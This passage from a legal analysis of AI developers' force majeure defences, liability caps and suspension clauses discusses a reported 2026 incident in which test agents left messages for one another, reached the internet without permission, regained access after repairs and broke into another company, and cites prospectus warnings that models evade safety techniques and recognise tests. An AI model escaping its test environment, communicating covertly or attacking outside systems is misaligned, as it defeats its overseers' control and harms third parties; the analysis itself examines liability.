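Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view of software in 2005, though in that case the view helped the company. A software fault had caused a website to offer a laptop for €245 instead of €2,650. As Džipković explains, the courts treated the fault as the seller's own mistake, so German law let the seller out of the contract.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" on their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct the agents, but asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

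California has gone further by passing AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not affect other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can still argue that a hacker or a careless customer caused the loss.

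AB 316's effect on a force majeure clause is less clear. The legislature placed the statute among the Civil Code's provisions on negligence, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to contractual excuses. But its wording covers any action in which an AI system allegedly harmed the claimant. The developer might also argue that it is relying on its own lack of control, not on the system's autonomy. If the system's autonomy is the only reason the developer lacked control, a court may well decide that the two defences are the same.

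### Foreseeability and accepted risk

Whether an event was foreseeable depends heavily on how someone describes it. A developer would describe the July incident narrowly, because hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents, each with its own task, would organise themselves to attack an outside company. A claimant would describe it as an AI agent leaving its test environment and damaging someone else's computers, a possibility that people in the field had discussed for years.

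The developer can point to uncertainty that more effort would not have removed. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, and that a developer may discover them only after release, when they have already led to a serious safety incident. The company added that models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. A developer could therefore have tested thoroughly and still been misled by the results.

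OpenAI's records would make it harder for the company to argue that its agents were beyond its control. According to its own timeline, an agent first left a note for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage in early July, and OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the affected system. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by 8 July agents were communicating again and had regained access to the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

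OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. This may be true, but it is unlikely to help much in court, because the law ordinarily treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Otherwise, a developer could make events unforeseeable by keeping its teams from talking to each other.

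Some doctrines depend on whether the parties could have foreseen an event, usually at the time they signed the contract. A customer that signed in 2023 would have had to show that an escape was foreseeable on the evidence available then. After OpenAI and METR published their reports in August 2026, no large developer could plausibly claim to be unaware of the possibility. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

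Anthropic's prospectus makes a force majeure excuse even harder to argue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warnings that advanced systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that misaligned behaviour inside the company (conduct that departs from what the people in charge intended) could lead to models operating "outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so it might become less able to measure the problem.

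A developer would answer that a prospectus doesn't reliably show what a company expects. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company that warned investors about earthquakes would not lose its force majeure excuse if one struck.

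That answer works for the vaguer warnings. It is weaker for warnings about a model gaining access to other people's systems, because Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had already done so. A court would also notice a conflict in the developer's case. To show that an agent was beyond its control, the developer has to stress how unpredictable these systems are, which makes it harder to argue that it did not expect trouble.

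Whether the developer accepted the risk is a separate question from whether it foresaw the risk, because people can foresee an event without agreeing to bear the loss. Albader thinks every plea of force majeure for autonomous weapons fails on this point, even if it meets every other requirement. In her view, a state that takes every precaution against a malfunction and still deploys the weapon has accepted that it may malfunction. If states did not carry this risk, nobody would be responsible for the harm. She compares this to the convention on damage by space objects, under which a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground.

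The comparison partly undercuts her argument. States had to sign a treaty to take on the risk of falling satellites, which suggests that launching one would not have been enough. Under her reasoning, taking precautions is also evidence against the party that took them. In contract law, a party accepts a risk mainly through what it promises, as Kel Kim did when it promised to keep its skating rink insured. The parties could also shift the risk to the customer by listing unintended behaviour by the model as a force majeure event. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard clauses do not do this, and a large customer that noticed such a term would probably ask to have it removed.

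### Events that a party brings about

The leading English case on self-induced events is *The Super Servant Two*, reported in 1990. Wijsmuller, a Dutch company, had agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to Rotterdam on either of two specialised vessels. It planned to use the *Super Servant Two* and committed the *Super Servant One* to other customers. The *Super Servant Two* sank before the voyage, and Wijsmuller told the rig's owners that it would not carry the rig on either vessel.

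The Court of Appeal held that Wijsmuller could not rely on the general law of frustration, even if it had not been careless, because it still had one vessel afloat and had chosen to use it for someone else. But Wijsmuller could cancel under the contract's force majeure clause, which covered perils of the sea, if the other vessel had sunk without negligence by the company or its employees.

A developer would therefore do better to rely on the force majeure clause than on frustration. If an arbitrator read the clause in the same way, the decision to run a test would not rule out the defence, just as the decision to send a vessel to sea did not, but the developer would have to show that it had run the test with proper care. Frustration would be much harder to establish. Suppose the escaped agent wrecks half of the developer's servers, and the developer uses the other half for its biggest customers.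 An English court could hold that the remaining customers' contracts continue, because the developer's own choice left them without service.

International law has a similar rule. A state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors, though it may keep the defence if it merely contributed in good faith. Albader recalls that in 1906 French officers at firing practice accidentally killed an American aboard a passing ship, and France had to pay because its officers had been careless. A state may have the defence if its military aircraft accidentally releases bombs while in distress, provided that the state could not have avoided the distress.

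OpenAI runs evaluations like the one in July to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. To do this, it has to let the models attempt things that a released product would refuse. A developer could fairly argue that if every accident in a test counted as the developer's own doing, developers might test less, and the public would discover the dangerous capabilities instead.

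But a developer that loses its excuse is bearing the cost of an accident it was in the best position to prevent, rather than being punished for testing. Its customers had no say in how it ran the test. The argument for testing also does not explain why the tests had to be so close to systems through which agents could reach the internet. A court hearing negligence claims would have to decide how careful OpenAI was in July. But a developer that had received similar warnings, made repairs and then resumed testing would find it difficult to argue that an accident was beyond its control.

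### Whether the act prevented performance

The July incident was serious, but according to OpenAI it did not affect customer data or the functionality and availability of its products. No customer could have complained of an interruption, so OpenAI had none to excuse. An agent can do great damage elsewhere without interrupting the developer's service to its customers.

The developer itself is more likely to interrupt the service. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its largest training runs. A delay like that could make a developer miss the date by which it had promised a customer a new model. The customer would argue that the developer chose to stop and that nothing prevented it from continuing.

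This objection seems harsh where the only alternative was to keep running a system that was attacking people. A court could reasonably say that the escape caused the shutdown and that any responsible company would have done the same. It would still ask how much of the shutdown was necessary. A developer that took every product offline for a month because of one experimental model would have to explain why, and the court would then have to consider again who caused the escape.

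Many failures by AI systems are poor performance of the contract, so they do not fit the premise that an event prevented performance. Džipković gives the example of a company that promises to test electronic components with an AI inspection system. The company sets up and maintains the system properly, but the system passes some defective components as safe. The company was able to inspect the components but did it badly, and it could have used people or a different system to check the results.

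### Which claims the excuse reaches

Even if the developer proves everything so far, its clause excuses only a failure or delay in performance. The customer in the example lost $300 million because the developer's agent damaged the customer's computers, not because a service was late. It would have had the same complaint if it had never bought anything from the developer.

If the developer had promised in the contract to protect the customer's data with reasonable security, it might try to bring this damage within the clause by calling the intrusion a failure to perform that promise. This would rarely change the result, because a developer that took reasonable security measures has kept the promise and needs no excuse, while one that didn't can hardly show that the failure was beyond its reasonable control. The clause could make a difference if the developer had given an absolute guarantee,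 for instance that nobody would ever gain access to the customer's files.

Even a complete victory on force majeure would do almost nothing to save this developer, because $60 billion of the $61.3 billion in claims, or about 98 per cent, comes from victims who have no contract and are not bound by the clause. Another $1 billion is owed to the compute supplier, and courts are slow to excuse debts. The remaining $300 million, about half of one per cent of the total, is the customer's claim, and most of it is for damage that the clause was not written for.

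A state's plea of force majeure would have a much wider effect than a force majeure clause in a software contract. Under Article 23, a successful plea means that the state's act was not wrongful, so it would defeat claims over civilians killed by a weapon. This may be why Albader, who fears that nobody would answer for the deaths, is so reluctant to allow the plea. A contract clause cannot create that particular gap in responsibility.

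### Where a careful company owes nothing

In some countries a company may escape contractual liability without proving force majeure. Under German law, for example, a party that breaks a contract owes damages only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The law presumes fault, but the party can prove otherwise. Common-law systems generally hold a party liable for breaking a contract whether or not it was careless, and French law does the same where a party has promised a specific result.

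Džipković argues that autonomous AI opens a "liability gap" in such legal systems. If a company keeps full control of an AI tool, it ought to notice the tool's mistakes, and a court can blame it for missing them. If the AI makes its own decisions and the company cannot follow or interrupt them, the company can avoid liability by showing that it chose, maintained and used the AI properly. Nobody can sue the AI itself. Citing the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, she concludes that the loss stays with the customer.

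A court could find that a company was careless to hand an important task to a system it cannot supervise. Džipković accepts that contract law already includes a duty to choose suitable tools, but she doubts that even diligent companies can judge how reliable a complex system is. Her doubt is reasonable for a small business that buys access to a model, but less persuasive for the developer that trained it.

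Džipković considers four ways to close the gap. Making the AI system a legal person would achieve little, since it would have no assets from which to pay. Treating it as the company's legal agent would not help either, because agency law mostly concerns how contracts are made. German law holds a company responsible for the faults of its human helpers, and some scholars would extend that rule to AI so that a company could not improve its position by replacing staff with software. She objects that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be a helper under this rule. She prefers strict liability with exceptions, as in the Dutch Civil Code. Under that code, a party that uses an unsuitable thing to perform a contract is liable for the result unless that would be unreasonable, for example because the other party supplied the thing or the state required its use.

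Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, is more optimistic about existing law. He concludes that ordinary contract law is flexible enough to deal with the legal status and unexpected outputs of AI systems that make contracts, without a special regime. The disagreement matters little for customers who contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic under Irish or California law. It could matter a good deal to someone who hires a German firm that relies on a developer's model. If the firm proved that it had been careful, its customer would have no contract claim against the firm and no contract with the developer.

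### Five cases, from the best fit to the worst

The force majeure excuse fits some accidents much better than it fits the escape of a developer's own AI system. The table ranks five accidents by how well the excuse fits, assuming that each claim is about an interrupted or defective service.

| Case | Beyond the developer's control? | Foreseeable? | Did the developer bring it about? | Does it prevent performance? |
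|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's system attacks the developer | Probably, if its defences were reasonable | Increasingly | No | Yes, if the service goes down |
| A thief steals the model's weights | Yes after the theft, doubtful before it | Yes | Only through poor security | Rarely |
| A customer misuses the model | In part | Yes | Only through poor safeguards | Rarely |
| An agent escapes during a test | Doubtful | Increasingly | Probably | Sometimes |
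| The model makes an ordinary error | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If another company's agents disable a developer's servers, the developer is in much the same position as the victim of any cyberattack. Hugging Face was in this position in July. If the intrusion had stopped it from serving its customers, it would have had a far better claim to an excuse than OpenAI, though its customers could have asked whether it had left its systems too easy to enter. Albader argues that a state should not plead force majeure even when insurgents build their own autonomous weapons, because experts have long predicted that such weapons would spread. Applied to contracts, her argument would rule out the excuse for nearly every cyberattack, and clauses that do not mention foreseeability give no reason to go that far. But OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon, so the standard for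 reasonable defences will probably rise.

To be excused, a developer needs an event that actually interrupts its performance. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation even if its own models did no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Losing business or reputation after a rival's accident would not excuse a developer from its contracts.

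If a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, the thief can run the model and the developer has lost control of that copy. This resembles the hijacked weapon in Albader's article. She accepts that a hijacking may be an outside event to which the state did not contribute, and that the state may be unable to stop what follows, but she still holds that the state accepted the risk by deploying something that others could hack. A developer has a similar problem, since Anthropic's prospectus names hostile states and the company's own insiders as possible thieves. The dispute would mostly be about the developer's security before the theft. The developer would also seldom need the excuse, because it keeps its own copy of the weights and can go on serving customers. The stolen copy's victims would be suing over harm, which the clause does not cover.

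When a customer misuses an AI system, the developer's position depends on who is claiming. In Džipković's view, a customer that feeds an AI tool incomplete or outdated data and relies blindly on the output cannot blame the supplier, because the customer caused its own loss. The developer can defeat that claim without relying on force majeure. Anthropic nevertheless expects claims from customers who configured, deployed or supervised an agent themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. If one customer's misuse disrupts the service for everyone else, the developer can argue that it did not direct the misuse. The other customers would answer that the developer sold the access, designed the safeguards and could have closed the account.

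If an agent escapes during testing, the developer can at least argue that it acted against its instructions. Almost everything else counts against the developer, which designed the test, set the safeguards and was the only party able to monitor the agent. The developer would have a real argument if the escape were the first of its kind and happened despite careful precautions, but developers that test agents after July 2026 can no longer describe an escape as the first.

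AI models are known to make ordinary errors, such as giving a wrong answer or writing faulty code. When one does, no outside event has occurred, and nothing has prevented the developer from providing the service. Never promising accuracy is a simpler protection for the developer than force majeure. OpenAI's business terms already take this approach.

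## Government orders, supply failures and AI disruption as excuses

A developer has a better claim to an excuse when the event comes from outside the company. The closest thing to a test came in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 earlier that month. It was the first public model in the company's most powerful class, and its safeguards stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 was a similar model with more restricted access.

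According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive, an order restricting who may receive American technology, required Anthropic to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

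CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the two models for everyone because it could not reliably screen users by nationality, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would restore access from the following day, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days and the outage about 19.

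Most customers would have had little to sue over. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer the services "as is" and "as available", disclaim any promise of uninterrupted use, and do not promise access to a particular model. Customers could also switch to another Anthropic model or, under the terms, terminate at any time without giving a reason.

A customer that had negotiated a firmer contract would have had a better claim. Suppose a software company paid $2 million for a contract that guaranteed a year of access to Fable 5 by name. Nineteen days of that access are worth about $104,000, and the company might have lost much more if it had built a product on the model.

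### Suspension clauses

If that customer's contract kept Anthropic's other standard terms, Anthropic could rely on its suspension clause before turning to force majeure. The clause gives Anthropic a right to suspend service, so using it properly does not breach the contract and needs no excuse. OpenAI's contracts also have suspension clauses, but the grounds differ.

| | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's *Services Agreement* | OpenAI's *Business Terms* |
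|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Anthropic reasonably believes the law prohibits it from serving the customer | The law requires the suspension | The law requires the suspension |
| Danger | A risk to the services, or an attack on them | Dangerous use by the customer or its users | A security risk, or a credible risk of harm or liability to anyone |
| Cost and supply | Serving the customer would cost materially more, or a vendor cuts Anthropic off | Not a ground | Not a ground |
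| Liability for a suspension | None | Nothing express | Nothing express |

Anthropic's clause protects the developer most, because it excludes liability for any loss a suspension causes, including lost profits. But Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the problem is over.

The clause plainly covers a customer in France. It less clearly covers an American company whose staff are all American citizens, because the directive did not prohibit Anthropic from serving that company. Anthropic would answer that it could not tell who was using an account, and that the clause requires only a reasonable belief. It could add that checking every user's nationality would have materially increased its costs, which is a separate ground for suspension. These answers are good for the first few days but weaken as an outage goes on, particularly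 against a customer that offers to prove who its users are.

Anthropic's clause also helps the company if the order was legally doubtful, because a reasonable belief that the order was binding would be enough, even if a court later disagreed. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the order raised questions about whether the government can use export controls to regulate access to AI models.

Courts do not always give full effect to a broad right to stop. Two federal appeals decisions from 2023, both cited by Quinn Emanuel, concern universities that moved away from normal teaching during the pandemic. Pace University could rely on its emergency closings provision, which covered only unforeseen circumstances beyond its control and gave examples. New York University claimed in its disclaimer an "unfettered" power to change courses without notice, and the court allowed the claims against it to continue.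 Anthropic's clause is closer to Pace's where it deals with legal prohibitions and attacks. The right to suspend because costs have risen is more vulnerable, since it would let Anthropic get out of a contract that had become unprofitable.

### The order as force majeure

Without a suspension clause, Anthropic would have had to rely on force majeure. An export control order is a standard example of an event outside a company's control, and OpenAI's clause lists governmental action. California also recognizes "operation of law" as an excuse, which a contract cannot remove.

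Causation is harder to show, because the order prevented Anthropic from serving foreign nationals, but Anthropic itself chose to disconnect Americans. Its force majeure clause excuses a failure only "to the extent" that outside circumstances caused it, so a claimant would argue that the clause does not excuse cutting off American users.

That seems too strict for the evening of 12 June. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its customers within hours, and serving even one foreign national could have broken the law. A court would look more closely at the second week. The government's decision of 26 June relied on a list of named organisations, which suggests that Anthropic could have served some customers without checking every individual. But that list needed the government's permission, and it covered Mythos 5 rather than a product used by the general public.

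Developers will find it harder next time to say that they could not screen users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the episode by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

Future orders will also be easier to foresee. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that David Linthicum, a technology analyst, argued within days that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention. Anthropic has since told investors that similar actions could happen again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Quinn Emanuel considers export controls a well-known risk for companies signing AI infrastructure contracts today, and expects parties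 to have difficulty claiming surprise. A developer can largely avoid the argument that an order was foreseeable by listing government orders in its force majeure clause, because the parties have then decided who bears the risk even though they foresaw it, but Anthropic's standard clause lists no events.

### When the developer provokes the order

When a government shuts down a model, the reason will often be something the developer did. Customers would then argue that the developer's own failure led to the order.

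In the Fable 5 case this argument is fairly weak. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers got the model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. If they were right, the order was not caused by a defect specific to Fable 5. The government's process was also hard to predict, since it did not have other agencies review the order, according to S&P Global (2026).

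Customers would reply that Anthropic ended the problem by improving its product. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the company added a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit the model, before access returned. If a classifier could satisfy the government in June, customers would ask why Anthropic had not built it before the launch. But a repair made under pressure does not show that Anthropic was careless in designing the original safeguards. Anthropic says that it and outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. It had also said at the launch that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. This admission helps to show that the flaw was unavoidable, but makes it harder to call the flaw unexpected.

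The developer in the invented example is in a much worse position, because an order to shut down its models would be a predictable response to 200 deaths. If the escape resulted from poor precautions, a court would probably treat the order as part of the same self-induced event. The order might still excuse the developer in one limited sense from the day it arrived, because no court would require a company to break the law by switching its models back on. But the developer could have to pay damages for putting itself in that position.

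In an intermediate case, an AI escapes despite the developer's careful precautions, and the government then issues an order that goes further than the danger requires. Most of the customers' losses would come from the government's choice. Most courts would struggle to say exactly how much of the outage the developer caused, and that uncertainty would count against the developer because it has to prove its excuse.

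### Voluntary pauses

A developer that stops without a government order controls that decision, which makes force majeure very difficult to plead. In the New York case about the voluntary plant closure, even costly environmental regulations did not excuse the company, according to Quinn Emanuel.

A pause in training, such as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in, usually breaks no promise to customers, because they buy access to existing models. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is more serious, and the suspension clauses lead to quite different results.

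OpenAI's *Business Terms* would probably cover withdrawing a model for safety reasons, because they allow suspension to prevent a credible risk of harm to any third party. The May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement* is narrower. It allows OpenAI to act against a "Security Emergency", which it defines as dangerous use of the services by the customer or its users. If OpenAI found that a model was dangerous whoever used it, or that its own internal copy had escaped, a blameless customer could argue that there was no such emergency. Anthropic's clause refers to a risk "to" the services. That wording does not naturally describe a model that endangers other people, although a court might accept that a dangerous fault also puts the service at risk.

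OpenAI could also describe the withdrawal as an update. Under the *Services Agreement*, if an update materially reduces what the services can do, the customer can choose to terminate within five business days after OpenAI's notice. Terminating may be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately unless the customer terminated "for cause", and the agreement does not specify whether terminating over an update counts.

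A government may also ask a developer to restrict a model without ordering it to. In late June, two weeks after the Anthropic directive, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would first release its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners approved by the administration, at the government's request. Suppose OpenAI had promised a customer immediate access. Its force majeure clause covers "governmental action", and a request is an action in the ordinary sense. The customer would say that OpenAI could have refused. OpenAI could cite the Anthropic directive and argue that a request backed by a credible threat of an order left it no reasonable choice. A court might well accept this argument under a clause that refers to reasonable control, but would be less likely to accept the request as "operation of law" under California's statute, because a request does not legally prevent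 anything.

A developer therefore has better legal protection if it waits for a government order than if it withdraws a dangerous model on its own initiative. This is a poor incentive, since the developer will usually know about the danger first. Developers can reduce the problem by reserving a contractual right to withdraw a model for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in its *Business Terms*. Customers may object that the developer would decide for itself what counts as danger, and could use the right to retire a model that had become too expensive to run. Requiring the developer to restore service promptly, or to refund fees for the lost period, would answer much of that objection.

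### Payments for processing power

The same developers are also customers, and their largest contracts are for processing power. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company must pay about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. Anthropic cannot cancel most of these agreements. It will spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, "regardless of actual usage".

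Spread evenly, $450 billion is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, but it was growing quickly, with $16.8 billion coming in the last three months. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could survive a bad quarter, but an order that kept its main products offline for a year would leave it with very large bills and much less income.

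Force majeure would rarely help with those bills. These contracts are often called take-or-pay, because the buyer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it takes delivery. They are meant to put the risk of falling demand on the buyer, so that the supplier can afford to build data centres years in advance. Letting a buyer stop paying when it no longer needed the processors would defeat that purpose. An order or an accident can make it impossible to run a model, but it does not usually stop a bank transfer, which is another reason courts seldom excuse payment.

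The developer in the example owes its compute supplier $1 billion. If the government has shut down the developer's models, the developer might argue that it has no use for the processors and the contract has lost its purpose. The argument fails for processing power the developer has already received, because frustration generally ends future duties and leaves existing debts in place. The argument is slightly better for any part of the sum that covers the coming year, but the supplier's machines still work, and the developer may be able to use them for permitted work or sell the capacity to someone else. A take-or-pay term would probably defeat the argument altogether.

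Two changes to the facts would help the developer. If a court or government froze the developer's bank accounts, the law would prevent it from paying and could excuse the delay, but it would still owe the money. If the supplier disconnected the developer after the escape, the developer could refuse to pay for the capacity the supplier withheld, unless the contract let the supplier disconnect it and keep charging.

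A right to leave the contract is worth far more than either argument. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an investment company's profile of Anthropic, describes a contract for SpaceX's data centres that costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total. Either side can reportedly leave on 90 days' notice. If so, Anthropic could limit its remaining bill to roughly $3.75 billion at any time, without having to prove that anything had gone wrong.

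### Delays in the supply chain

A developer may also fail its customers because a supplier did not deliver on time. A new data centre depends on chips, memory, electricity and builders, and a delay in any of them can affect every contract that follows. Quinn Emanuel warns that an excuse under one contract does not automatically apply to the next. For example, the electricity company may have an excuse for connecting a site late, while the developer that planned to use the site still owes its customers the promised service.

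Whether a supply failure excuses a developer depends heavily on the contract's wording. In a 2025 case, a federal court in New York enforced a clause that excused delays caused by "supplier delays". Energy contracts often rule out this excuse, and one clause quoted by Quinn Emanuel excludes any "loss or failure of either Party's markets or supplies". If a clause refers only to events beyond a party's control, it is unclear whether supply failures count. Memory chip shortages are now so well known that a developer signing a contract today could hardly claim they were unexpected.

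Causation can be a problem here too. In an example from Quinn Emanuel, a contractor is already 60 days late with a building's electrical work when a tariff takes effect, so it cannot blame the tariff for those 60 days.

Anthropic's suspension clause solves much of this problem for the company. It lets Anthropic suspend customers without liability if any vendor suspends or terminates a service Anthropic needs. Read literally, the clause would apply even if the vendor had cut Anthropic off for not paying its bills. An arbitrator might refuse to let Anthropic benefit from its own default, but the clause contains no such exception.

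### Loans and AI disruption

Legal 500's *Acts Of God, Acts Of AI* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 27 October 2026 that private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, have begun to negotiate relief from certain loan defaults caused by AI disruption. H.I.G. Capital reportedly obtained such terms in a €470 million financing for its purchase of Terras Group, a German infrastructure engineering company. Lenders rejected similar language in Bain Capital's financing of Everllence.

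The Terras terms reportedly adjust the calculation of the borrower's earnings for the effects of AI and let the borrower delay the consequences of certain payment defaults. The earnings adjustment matters because loan agreements often limit a company's debt to a multiple of its earnings. In an invented example, a company owes €470 million and may owe no more than six times its annual earnings. If those earnings fall from €90 million to €70 million, its debt rises from 5.2 to 6.7 times earnings, which breaks the limit. If it can add back €15 million as the effect of AI, the ratio becomes 5.5 and the company stays within the limit, though it has no more cash than before.

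Borrowers have to negotiate for this relief because a fall in revenue is not ordinarily force majeure. Lower revenue makes payment harder but does not prevent it, as in the Stone Brewing case, and every business takes the risk that customers will go elsewhere. In a 2015 Michigan case cited by Quinn Emanuel, a solar panel manufacturer blamed a trade war between the United States and China for its failure to perform. The court held that the real cause was a fall in prices that had made its panels unprofitable, not an act of government. It added that the company could have negotiated a clause covering that risk, which is roughly what H.I.G. has now done.

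AI competition also fits poorly under force majeure, which was designed for events such as floods and strikes. Legal 500 notes that this competition may have no clear beginning or end, so it may be unclear when the borrower's relief should start or stop. The borrower would also have to prove that it lost customers to AI rather than to bad management or a weak economy. Lenders have a reason to refuse this relief, since it would apply just as the borrower becomes less likely to repay them.

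These clauses could still matter after a catastrophe. If an escaped AI agent closed a borrower's factory for three months, the borrower could point to a specific event on a specific date and prove the interruption. Whether "AI disruption" covers such an event, or only gradual competition, would depend on the contract's definition, which the parties probably wrote with competition in mind.

### A catastrophe caused by another developer

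A force majeure excuse fits best when a different developer causes the disaster. Suppose a rival's agent escapes and kills 200 people, and the government orders every developer to switch off comparable models for a month. A developer with no part in the accident did not cause the order and cannot lawfully ignore it. If its contract has a clause like OpenAI's, government action is one of the listed excuses. A customer paying $2 million a year loses about $167,000 worth of service, and would find it very hard to recover any other loss from this developer.

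The customer would still have some arguments. If the order covered only the most powerful models, the developer would have to keep the others running, as Anthropic did in June. If the developer's own systems had the same flaw and it had ignored warnings about it, the customer could argue that the order was partly the developer's fault. A customer under New York law might add that by late 2026 everyone in the industry could foresee both the accident and the government's reaction. That argument should carry less weight where the contract names government action, because the parties have already decided who bears that risk.

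The position is similar if the rival's agent attacks the developer directly and destroys its servers. But if the developer owed its own compute supplier $1 billion, it would still have to pay, because neither the attack nor the order would stop it from sending the money.

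## Liability caps and exclusions, and when courts set them aside

If a developer has no excuse for failing to perform, it has broken its contract, and what it pays depends on the contract's limits. In the developers' standard terms, four clauses apply in sequence. A warranty disclaimer leaves the customer with few promises to enforce. An exclusion removes whole categories of loss, mainly consequential damages such as lost profits. A liability cap limits the total payable for the remaining losses, usually to the fees the customer paid over twelve months. An arbitration clause sends the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

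Suppose the customer's $300 million loss in the example consisted of $180 million in system repair costs and $120 million in profits lost while the systems were down. The exclusion bars recovery of the lost profits, and the cap limits recovery of the repair costs to $2 million. The exclusion makes no difference here, because the cap alone would reduce the full claim to $2 million. It matters more for smaller losses. A customer that spent $1 million on repairs and lost $5 million in profits would recover $1 million, half of what the cap allows.

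A cap based on past fees is especially hard on new customers. If this customer had signed up a month before the escape and paid monthly, the cap would be about $167,000.

### The current texts

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. Neither the cap nor the agreement's exclusion of liability applies to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or wilful misconduct. The business terms dated 1 January 2026 keep these exceptions to the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026). ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* had recorded no change to them by 21 October.

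Anthropic's commercial terms exempt only indemnities from their liability limits. The limits cover negligence and strict product liability, even if the loss was foreseeable, and apply "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". A customer that proves gross negligence against Anthropic therefore needs a rule of law that overrides the contract, while an OpenAI customer can rely on the contract itself.

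Consumers can recover less, though their losses are usually smaller too. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cap it at the greater of six months' fees or $100. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore claim up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could claim up to $100 from either.

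| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees or $100 | 6 months' fees or $100 |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses and lost profits | The same, plus lost data and the cost of substitutes | Indirect losses, lost profits and lost data | All damages, including direct ones |
| Exceptions to the cap | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities, the customer's payments | Indemnities | None, beyond what the law requires | None, beyond what the law requires |
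| Expressly covers negligence? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI's exceptions differ in effect. If OpenAI breaks its promise to maintain its listed security measures, the customer can claim lost profits, but the cap still applies. The customer in the example could claim $300 million instead of $180 million, and would still receive $2 million.

The *Services Agreement* also disclaims all liability for beta services, "despite anything to the contrary". Read literally, this overrides even the exception for gross negligence. Developers often release new kinds of agent as previews, so customers could have the least protection when they use OpenAI's least-tested products. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the disclaimer after a grossly negligent release.

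### Whether the cap covers an escaped agent

The customer could argue that the liability cap in its subscription contract does not apply to its claim at all, because the agent escaped from the developer's own test and not from anything the customer had bought.

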